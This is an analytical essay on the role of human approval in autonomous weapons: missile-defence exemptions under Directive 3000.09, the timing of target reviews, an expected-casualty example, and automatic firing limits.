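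The UK Ministry of Defence expects more fights in which opposing AI systems try to detect and deceive each other faster than people can follow. It thinks speed at the tactical level will favour the side that best combines people and machines. A side that requires no approvals may then win battles against one that requires them.

This argument is convincing for missile defence, and existing policy largely reflects it. Under Directive 3000.09, some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against very fast attacks do not need the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. The commander makes her decision when she switches the system on. She can pass all five tests if she has time to check which friendly aircraft are nearby and can restrict the system to objects that fly low and fast. The software criteria were too broad in the Patriot that shot down the Tornado.

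The argument is much weaker for a list of people. Analysts can examine a man's suspected membership in an armed group days before anyone knows where he will sleep. Only the final check, on who else is in the house, has to be quick. Reviews can also run alongside other work. If an aircraft needs 40 minutes to reach its target, a half-hour review that starts at takeoff does not delay the strike, provided the crew can still turn back.

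Some targets fall between these cases, such as a rocket launcher that will probably fire in ten minutes. Suppose its rockets would kill five people, the software is 90 per cent likely to have identified the launcher correctly, and a strike on the wrong vehicle would kill its two occupants. On average, an immediate strike would save 4.5 lives and kill 0.2 innocent people. An officer who insisted on taking half an hour to decide would be choosing the worse result. If the same vehicle were parked beside a clinic and the strike would kill 15 patients, the same ten-minute deadline would not justify an attack.

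The Ministry says that even very fast systems need human oversight, because machines that react to each other can behave in ways their managers never intended. A person often can't take over in time, so automatic limits can help. A commander could set a battery to stop after six launches, or as soon as a target turns away, and stay off until a person restarts it.

An officer's approval is only formal if she has ten seconds to decide, sees only what the software shows her and could never realistically refuse. Such approval delays the shot without making it any safer, so even people who want tight human control have no reason to defend it. An army could remove the approval step and classify the weapon as autonomous, which would at least make it subject to the rules for autonomous weapons. Or it could pay for the extra reviewers and sensors that would allow her to refuse.
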